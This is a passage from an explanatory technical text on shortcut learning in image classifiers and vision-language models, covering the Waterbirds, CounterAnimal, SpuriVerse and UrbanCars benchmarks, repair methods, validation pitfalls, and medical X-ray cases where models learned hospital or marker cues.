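Captions describe whole pictures, so the vector for "waterbird" may reflect water as well as birds. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for the type of bird and one for the scenery, with positive values for waterbirds and water. A photo of a landbird on a lake might have the vector (−0.6, 0.8). If the vectors for "waterbird" and "landbird" are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), their cosines with the photo's vector are 0.28 and −0.28, so the model wrongly classifies the bird as a waterbird. If the descriptions were mostly about the bird,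 with vectors (0.96, 0.28) and (−0.96, −0.28), the cosines would be −0.35 and 0.35, and the model would classify the bird correctly. The wording of the descriptions can therefore change how much the background affects the classification.

### Waterbirds without training

Roder and Schweighofer, who developed the background-swapping method, also tested three large pretrained models on Waterbirds without further training. SAM 3 outlines objects that match a short text prompt, and Qwen3-VL gives written answers to questions about pictures. The last two rows of the table show Roder and Schweighofer's ResNet-50 for comparison.

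| Model | How it chose the class | Worst group | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Closest class name | 31.5% | 60.0% |
| SAM 3 | Class with the largest outlined area | 38.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | Answer to a question, with an instruction to ignore the background | 70.6% | 86.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Standard training with minority images | 74.9% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Standard training without minority images | 33.4% | 68.4% |

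CLIP and SAM 3 did worse than random guessing in their worst groups. The comparison with Qwen3-VL is uneven, because only Qwen3-VL received a warning about the background. Roder and Schweighofer report that its performance dropped significantly without the warning, but give no figure. The rule for SAM 3 is also crude, because a small difference in area decides the answer if the model outlines the same bird for both class names.

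Other published results for CLIP are mostly better but still poor. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) gives the accuracy of four CLIP networks on each group.

| CLIP network | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88.5% | 34.6% | 59.0% | 94.4% |
| B | 95.6% | 63.8% | 50.9% | 86.0% |
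| C | 95.3% | 52.5% | 71.0% | 92.5% |
| D | 96.3% | 71.7% | 41.3% | 68.9% |

All four networks did much worse when the background didn't match the bird. But worst-group accuracy also reflects a general preference for one class. Network D recognised only 68.9% of waterbirds even on water, so its worst-group accuracy of 41.3% is partly due to a tendency to answer "landbird". Different prompt wording could change that preference without changing how much the model uses the background.

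The class names probably explain some of CLIP's 31.5%, because "landbird" and "waterbird" contain words for the background. One remedy is to describe each class in several settings and average the text vectors. If both classes get the same settings, the scenery adds about equally to both scores and influences the answer less. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) lists descriptions of this kind, such as "a photo of a landbird in forest". In *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023), adding specific settings such as "ocean" raised worst-group accuracy, general ones such as "water" helped less, and poorly chosen keywords such as "bird" lowered it.

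How a model combines the parts of an image also matters. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that, without training on Waterbirds, a CLIP-style model reached 38.8% accuracy in the worst group, while a modified version that keeps the strongest response from anywhere in the image reached 74.9%. The researchers also changed how they pretrained the modified version's two networks, so the new way of combining parts may not account for the whole gain.

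On the Spawrious dog pictures, where the breed names don't mention a background, CLIP did much better. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.3%, 87.2% and 79.9% on three of the six tests, where the best of the trained methods reached 72.5%, 78.0% and 66.7%. A trained method scored higher on the other three, by less than two points on two of them. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that CLIP had seen many dogs in training, and that dog breeds have no strong link with particular scenery. Waterbirds, by contrast, spend much of their time near water.

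### CounterAnimal and the problem of choosing hard images

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, using plain animal names that give no hint about the background. They labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they compared the background on which one CLIP model was most accurate with the one on which it was least accurate, and kept the animal if the gap in accuracy exceeded five points. The resulting test, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 "easy" photographs and 5,926 "hard" ones.

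The CLIP model used for the selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees. The table shows the average results for several CLIP models.

| Model size | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, used for the selection | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| Small | OpenAI's | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
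| Large | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| Large | DataComp, a filtered collection | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| Largest | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

The drop is naturally largest for the model whose errors determined the selection, but it also appears in the others. The last model has the same design and training data as the one that scored 31.5% on Waterbirds, so that low score poorly predicts its performance on ordinary animal photographs.

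*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot explain the whole drop. Real photographs with different backgrounds often differ in other ways too. For instance, a vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree may have its wings folded and be partly hidden by branches.

Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP. This is weak evidence that the ImageNet models are more robust, because CLIP's errors determined which photographs were "hard". *From What to How* (2025) reports the opposite result, but on a test built from an ImageNet model's mistakes, using some of the spurious features that Neuhaus and colleagues had found. CLIP was more robust than ordinary linear classifiers on this test, although it did worse with ambiguous words such as "crane" and with writing in the picture.

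### SpuriVerse

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, from the mistakes of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o suggested which misleading cues might explain its errors, leaving 1,717 candidates. Human reviewers accepted 194.
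3. For each of these, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without it.
4. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene.
5. The researchers kept a case if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

This left 124 kinds of spurious correlation, each with one original picture and ten generated ones. In one example, a person holding an umbrella might lead a model to answer that it is raining, even though the picture shows sunshine. Only some of the cues were backgrounds, and the largest categories were eye-catching objects and objects that often appear together.

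The last filter is fairly loose because 30 points is only three pictures out of ten. If a cue had no effect and a model answered half the questions correctly by chance, its accuracy would still drop that much about 13% of the time. With three models, the chance of at least one such drop is about 34% if their errors are independent. Because 64% of the cases passed, many of the cues probably had a real effect, but some may have passed by luck.

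On the original pictures, the best closed model of the 15 tested scored 37.1% and two open models scored 37.9%, all below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. These scores don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because the study selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. The 124 cases are only 0.2% of the questions the study started with. The generated pictures give a fairer comparison: GPT-4o scored 47.0% on them, against 82.7% on ordinary questions. Newer models have since replaced those in the study.

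Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the generated pictures for some of the cues and tested it on other cues. Accuracy on the original pictures rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The model may have learned to use the whole scene, as the researchers suggest. It may also have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which was always wrong in the training examples but is usually right elsewhere. When ordinary questions were added to the training data, accuracy was 64.8% on the original pictures and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

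### Whether larger models solve the problem

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 open models on ImageNet, on hair colour in CelebA, and on UrbanCars. UrbanCars shows city and country cars with two misleading cues, the background and another object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The researchers used car types, such as "sedan" and "pickup", in the descriptions to avoid background words. The table shows rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

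| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition but no more reliable when both cues were misleading. Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored 4.2 points lower on average in the worst UrbanCars group. This differs from CounterAnimal, where larger models did better and more training data did not necessarily help. The two tests use different kinds of pictures and cues, so either pattern may fail to hold on other tasks. Both studies found that carefully filtered training data tended to help.

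ImageNet accuracy is a poor way to choose a model for this purpose. Three models scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. The CLIP model that scored 31.5% on Waterbirds reached 78.4% on UrbanCars. Developers therefore have to test the particular model and the exact descriptions they will use.

The newest models also sometimes report what usually goes with an object, even when it is absent from the picture. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models released that year on 452 photographs edited to remove an essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar. The models noticed that the part was missing in 40% to 70% of the photographs, compared with 98% for people. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.9%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 54.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 70.1%. On the unedited photographs, each of the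 nine correctly said that the part was visible at least 94% of the time. The benchmark did not test whether models rely on backgrounds.

### Removing the link between object and background

Several recent methods try to remove background associations from a model that has already learned them. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) does this without any training images. It splits the last four layers of a CLIP model into 4,096 components and describes each in words. A language model then rates how closely each description relates to backgrounds or locations, and the method switches off the components whose descriptions are rated 3 or higher out of 5.

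*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), published in August, uses further training. Its most successful version sorts pictures into two sets. The "retain" set shows an object without its usual surroundings, and the "forget" set shows the surroundings without the object. Training then minimises

loss = loss on the retain set + λ × penalty on the forget set

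The penalty is high if the model still predicts the missing object about as confidently as before, and decreases as that confidence falls. The table shows the results for a CLIP model on Waterbirds.

| Further training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 44.9% |
| Standard training | 93.5% | 54.4% |
| Group DRO | 83.3% | 73.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on data adapted from Waterbirds | 81.3% | 77.1% |
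| Unlearning | 90.9% | 79.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the adapted data came within 2.5 points of unlearning's accuracy in the worst group. Unlearning's main advantage here was keeping average accuracy about ten points higher.

The method also helped newer models that answer questions. On the researchers' own test of objects and contexts, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.3% to 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. The test pictures came from the same process as the training pictures, so the gains may be smaller on other pictures. On three other tests, fewer than 1% of an older model's answers changed from right to wrong. These errors mostly involved small, distant or partly hidden objects, where the surroundings can be useful evidence.

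A developer can also train a model on synthetic scenes. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, did this using the fact that an image's vector is roughly the sum of a foreground vector and a background vector. Their model reached more than 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without training on any minority-group images, close to the 92.2% from background swapping.

### Fine-tuning on a small biased dataset

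Fine-tuning a large model on a biased dataset can bring the shortcut back. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning CLIP with its own training objective on data with artificial spurious cues produced no more robustness than standard supervised training did. The shortcut can return even if the image network doesn't change. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that CLIP's robustness dropped significantly after researchers added a new last layer trained on ImageNet. The new layer had learned which features predicted the labels in ImageNet, including spurious ones.

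Fine-tuning can also raise worst-group accuracy. In the table above, standard training on Waterbirds raised CLIP's from 44.9% to 54.4%, probably because the training set contained some minority images. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) shows how much the choice of images matters. A classifier trained on CLIP features from the biased Waterbirds images reached 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 85.7% with last-layer retraining on balanced images. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 97.8% and 97.5%.

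A developer who has to fine-tune on biased data should therefore measure worst-group accuracy before and after, and can apply the same repairs used on smaller networks.

### When a small classifier is still the practical choice

Cost rarely rules out a large model for a small job. Luo and colleagues spent about $18 to run their test once on all nine models, or less than half a cent per answer. At that rate, running one model on a million pictures would cost a few thousand dollars. A wildlife project that processes millions of pictures a month might prefer a small classifier that runs on its own computer.

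Offline use favours small models too, but these need not be ordinary classifiers. The smallest model that Sarridis and colleagues tested has 63 million parameters, and all the models they tested ran on a single graphics card. MobileCLIP2, a family of models designed for phones, had the best average in the worst UrbanCars group, at 80.1%. A camera or tractor without a connection can't use services that run only over the internet. These services' answers can also vary between runs. When Luo and colleagues repeated their test, individual models gave the same verdict on only 77% to 95% of the edited pictures.

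Unusual images are a stronger reason to train a classifier. Roder and Schweighofer warn that SAM 3 may do poorly on industrial or scientific pictures that look very different from its training data. Web captions may also lack the distinctions a specialist needs, which is one difficulty in diagnosing crop disease (see "Crop disease diagnosis outside the laboratory").

A large model can still help to train a small one. Roder and Schweighofer used SAM 3 to outline the dogs in their training pictures, and it missed the dog in fewer than 0.1% of them. SAM 3 is about 30 times the size of the specialised network they used to find foregrounds, but a developer needs to run it only once, before training, and the finished classifier can work without it.

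## Judging whether a repair has worked

A repair can look successful because the test images contain the same cue as the training images. It can also work on one benchmark but fail on others, or weaken one shortcut while strengthening another.

### Validation images that share the bias

Developers choose settings, such as how long to train, by comparing models on validation images, which usually come from the same collection as the training images. Delzer and Bender studied what happens when that collection is small and heavily biased. They made eight datasets of 1,000 images each, two from each of four sources, and split each dataset into 800 training and 200 validation images. Each minority group had eight training and two validation images. They also used the rat follicle images described earlier, keeping their natural imbalance.

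In the Squares dataset, the classifier must tell whether a small square is dark or bright, and the brightness of the background is the spurious cue. In one version, the background matched the class in 98% of the training and validation images. After standard training, the network scored 97.5% on the validation images, but 51.1% on a balanced test and 1.8% in the worst group. A rule that used only the background would score 98%, 50% and 0% on the same three measures, so the network had learned almost nothing beyond the background cue.

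Scoring each group separately would reveal this failure, but with only two validation images per group, the score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, and every model is right on half of all images from a minority group. About five of the 20 will get both validation images right by luck and appear repaired.

Methods with many settings are therefore especially hard to tune. Delzer and Bender used validation accuracy to choose the settings for Projective ClArC, which removes an artefact's direction from the network's features. On the follicle images, the chosen model scored 76.6% on the test set. Changing only how the direction was estimated would have given 81.1%, but that model scored lower on the validation images.

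### Comparing five repairs

Delzer and Bender applied five repairs to the same biased networks. The table shows average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies. "Both" means the cue was skewed in both classes, and "one" means it was skewed in only one. Every method except counterfactual distillation received the true group labels.

| Dataset | No repair | Deep Feature Reweighting | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | Right Reason ClArC | Counterfactual distillation |
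|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, both | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Squares, one | 68.1% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 85.2% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, both | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Smiling, one | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair, both | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Blond hair, one | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
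| Tissue slides, both | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tissue slides, one | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Rat follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Counterfactual distillation came first in six of the nine cases but had the highest worst-group accuracy in only four. On the second set of tissue slides, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, partly because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the generated slides were realistic.

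Delzer and Bender's test of counterfactual distillation isn't independent, because Bender led the method's development and both researchers had published on it before. The "expert" was again a network trained on unbiased data, which gave the method an advantage. But the method received no group labels, and the researchers ran it for a single round with mostly default settings.

The conditions particularly disadvantaged Deep Feature Reweighting, which refits the last layer on balanced data. In eight of the nine cases it had only 32 images, all from the original training set. The network usually classified these perfectly already, so there was almost no error to learn from. On the follicles it had 372 images and came within 1.2 points of first place, a gap that one or two images could explain, since the follicle test set has only about 150. The comparison is good evidence that generating new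 minority images helps when real ones are extremely scarce, but it provides little evidence about projects with hundreds of real ones.

Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain group labels by clustering saliency maps with Spectral Relevance Analysis. The labels were good enough to use for only five of the nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually drew the clusters by hand on a plot. In one of the smiling datasets, only six of the 30 images in one supposed minority group belonged there. In the blond hair datasets, the clusters often reflected background colour instead of gender, which was the cue the researchers were looking for.

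Replacing the true labels with these usually lowered accuracy. On the follicles, Right Reason ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than no repair. But on the first Squares dataset it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, although only about three of the 1,000 labels had changed. A seven-point gain from slightly worse labels suggests that chance in choosing settings can easily produce differences of that size. The researchers also started from only one trained network per dataset, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence for ranking the methods.

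### Choosing settings without group labels

When validation images have no group labels, worst-class accuracy can sometimes stand in for worst-group accuracy. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested several rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with the best possible stopping point. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs.

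| Stop when this is highest | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | Mean of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the worst class | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy is easy to calculate and clearly better than overall accuracy. Part of its success probably comes from the choice of datasets, since four of the six have one class much rarer than another. A model that often misclassifies the rare class gets a low worst-class score, whether or not it uses a shortcut.

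The rule can fail when the cue is equally strong in every class, as in the Waterbirds training set. On validation images with the same proportions, a model that relied only on the background would have 95% accuracy in its worst class but 0% in its worst group. A developer then needs at least some images in which the cue suggests the wrong class.

### Benchmarks that disagree

A developer who chooses a repair from published results has to decide which benchmark to trust. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that methods often rank differently on different benchmarks. In one set of published results, Deep Feature Reweighting was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs in varied settings.

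Some of this disagreement may be noise. In another set of results from Yang and colleagues, where the methods had no group labels, Deep Feature Reweighting scored highest on both benchmarks, but its lead on NICO++ was smaller than the variation between runs.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

- Standard training must do noticeably worse on some groups than on others.
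- Different repair methods must get different scores.
- The benchmark must rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one model in the standard way and another with extra weight on small groups, then compare how well each predicts the labels in the worst test group:

K = log [P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | standard model)]

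A high K means the spurious cue makes the task much harder. K is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and about zero for ImageNetBG, which is based on the nine-class ImageNet test used earlier to measure background dependence.

ImageNetBG failed all three requirements. The standard deviation of accuracy between its groups was only 0.65 points, so it had no meaningfully worse group for a repair to help. This is a reason not to rank repairs by it, but background swaps can still be used to measure a model's dependence on the background. MultiNLI, a text benchmark, failed only the third requirement, as did a dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe built as a control with no usable spurious cue. Because the control met the first two requirements, unequal groups and varied scores are not enough to show that a benchmark measures shortcuts.

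Their advice is to calculate K for one's own dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that does best on it. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new problem. In five cases, the advice matched or beat both alternatives, which were to choose the method with the best average over all benchmarks or over only the valid ones. It beat the next best choice by at most 1.1 points. On MetaShift, the advice led to 72.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 80.0% for resampling the images so that every group was equally common.

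Resampling averaged 72.3% over the eight datasets, and the closest-benchmark method averaged 71.8%. Looking for a benchmark that resembles the problem is sensible, but K alone doesn't seem to capture the resemblance well enough. Calculating K also requires group labels, so it can't help with a cue nobody has identified. Resampling, reweighting and Group DRO did fairly well on most benchmarks, so they are reasonable first choices when no benchmark closely matches the problem.

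### Weakening one cue and strengthening another

Most benchmarks contain one known cue, but real photographs usually contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, the set of car pictures described earlier, to test how reducing a classifier's reliance on one cue affects its reliance on another. In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object beside the car. Only 0.25% of the images have both a mismatched background and a mismatched object.

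The table shows accuracy on images distributed like the training set, and the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues indicate the wrong class.

| Method | Cues labelled for training | Accuracy, training-like images | Drop, background wrong | Drop, object wrong | Drop, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
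| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Background | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Object | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

Group DRO cut the accuracy drop caused by a misleading background from 15.3 points to 4.2, but the drop caused by a misleading object more than doubled. A developer who knew only about the background would see only the first change and conclude that the repair had worked. The repair had partly replaced one shortcut with another, though the repaired model still did better than the original when both cues were wrong.

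Methods that infer the groups have a similar problem because a network learns different cues at different times. After one pass through the data, the standard model's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The length of the first run in Just Train Twice therefore affects which cue the method repairs. With one pass, the method reduced the background drop to 8.1 points but raised the object drop to 13.3. With two passes, the background drop was 23.3 points and the object drop was 5.3.

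Li and colleagues also found an unsuspected cue in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do, so ordinary validation could not reveal the problem. Their test, ImageNet-W, adds a similar watermark to every validation image. This lowered accuracy by 10.7 percentage points on average across a range of models, and by 26.7 points for a ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 49.4%. Part of the drop came from models labelling other objects as cartons.

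The evidence that repairs strengthen other cues is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Training on altered backgrounds reduced the background gap from 5.2 to 4.7 points. It also increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, but the validation set has only 50 carton pictures, so the increase amounts to three pictures. Across all classes, the loss caused by the watermark hardly changed.

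Li and colleagues' own method trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image and combines the layers' outputs. On UrbanCars, it reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It doesn't need group labels, but the developer has to know every cue in advance and be able to alter it. After any repair, it is therefore worth repeating the tests for all suspected cues, including those the original model passed, and searching again for new ones.

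### Does standard training do just as well?

Some large comparisons have found little benefit from special training methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared standard training with eight alternatives, including Group DRO and invariant risk minimisation. The study used seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons, and tested every model on a domain left out of training. Each method was tuned with 20 random settings. No method beat standard training by more than one percentage point of accuracy on average, whichever of three rules was used to choose among the settings.

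Many of these tasks test whether a model can handle a new style of picture, which differs from correcting its reliance on a known cue when the training data contain exceptions. One collection did have a strong spurious cue, the colour of handwritten digits. Every method scored about 52% when the researchers chose settings using images from the training domains. When they used images like those in the test instead, standard training scored 58.5% and invariant risk minimisation 70.2%.

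Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the second procedure a fair benchmark, because it selects models using images from the supposedly unseen domain. But it shows that invariant risk minimisation could produce a better model than the one chosen by validation on the training domains. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) also argues that spurious correlations in the validation images are an important reason why methods score poorly in this comparison.

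Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that how much a method helps depends on the type of problem. The table gives worst-group accuracy when neither training nor validation used group labels, so methods that normally balance groups balanced classes instead.

| Dataset | Smallest group's share of training | Standard training | Group DRO | Deep Feature Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
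| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 69.1% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 57.6% | 68.3% | 73.7% |
| CXRMultisite, chest X-rays | 0.2% | 50.1% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| MetaShift | 8.6% | 82.1% | 83.1% | 81.4% |
| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays | 2.6% | 68.6% | 67.4% | 67.1% |
| ImageNetBG | Not labelled | 76.8% | 76.4% | 74.4% |

The first four datasets contain spurious correlations. The special methods helped considerably on the three where exceptions to the correlation were very rare, but made little difference on MetaShift, where exceptions were more common. The main problem in MIMIC-CXR is that some kinds of patient are rare, and the main problem in ImageNetBG is that the test includes conditions missing from training. Neither method beat standard training on these two datasets.

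Refitting the classifier on balanced data gained an average of 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 for rare classes. On average, it gained nothing when some kinds of image were rare and lost 0.4 points when some kinds were missing from training. Standard training is therefore hard to beat when the training data contain no strong cue or when the validation images can't be used to identify a better model. A special method is usually worth trying when the training data contain a strong cue with rare exceptions and suitable validation images are available.

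### What to report

A higher worst-group accuracy can hide a rise in false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 X-rays show a disease. A model finds 60 of them and raises 50 false alarms, so 55% of its positive results are correct. After a repair, it finds 90 and raises 900 false alarms. Its accuracy on the worse class has risen from 60% to 90%, but only 9% of its positive results are correct. Yang and colleagues found that, in real datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision, the share of a model's answers for a class that are correct.

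A report on a repair should include at least the following:

- Average and worst-group accuracy before and after the repair, and for a standard model tuned with equal effort. If one class is rare, precision belongs here too.
- The number of training, validation and test images in each group. Measuring an accuracy of about 80% to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 250 independent images from that group.
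- An external test, on images from a site, device or season that contributed nothing to training. A balanced test made from the original collection can show that a known cue has lost its influence, but may still share other cues with the training data.
- Results from several seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, with the spread as well as the mean. Over three seeds, standard training on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 4.7 points in Yang and colleagues' study. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also repeated the search for settings and the division of the data, because a method can win through a lucky search.
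- How the developer chose the settings, including the number tried, the score used to compare them, and whether the validation images had group labels or contained the cue in the same proportions as the training images. If any test images influenced the choice, the result needs a new test set.

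## How failures come to light after release

Some shortcuts go undetected in every test on the developer's own images. People usually find them when a model is given images from another source, or when someone re-examines the original images to check something that wasn't checked before. Most of the well-documented cases involve research models that no hospital was using. The only approved product among the medical cases described here was a skin cancer classifier, and the evidence about it comes from an experiment, not from patients' records. The cases are therefore useful for learning how to find such failures, but they are poor evidence of how often the failures cause harm.

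### Another hospital's images

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. A research model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an area under the curve of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

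Much of the model's 0.931 score came from telling the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave 0.861. When the researchers scored the model on each hospital's X-rays separately, so that this difference couldn't help, it reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two systems. It responded strongly to a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. Covering the marker would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

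To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied between sets.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Area under the curve, same two hospitals | Area under the curve, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
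| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The model that scored worst at the training hospitals scored best in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern is hard to explain unless models were relying on cues about which hospital an image came from.

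Using a model only in the hospital where it was trained does not fully protect against reliance on background cues. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), so a model could have used the machine as a cue for pneumonia.

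The problem was more extreme in models built during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers had trained several published models on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took positive images from a public repository of 408 X-rays, many of them figures from scientific papers, and negative images from the NIH. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the repository and NIH images, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

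The researchers then confirmed one of the cues by swapping the small markers that show left or right between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Both changes were larger than those from at least 99% of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size.

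DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from hospitals they had not trained on. If either cue is correlated with the disease at both the training and test hospitals, external testing will not reveal that a network relies on it.

Testing for one cue at a time can rule out only the cues tested. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers designed to respond to a single cue, and found that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Other cues could still reveal the diagnosis in those three collections.

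### A second labelling of old images

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. In a large public collection of chest X-rays, many images labelled "pneumothorax" were taken after treatment and show the drain.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found a fault in a research model without collecting new images. A radiologist read through the model's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every image of a collapsed lung in the test set as "drain" or "no drain".

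Drains appeared in 80% of these images. The area under the curve was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure matched published results for this kind of model, so it did not look suspicious. Yet patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

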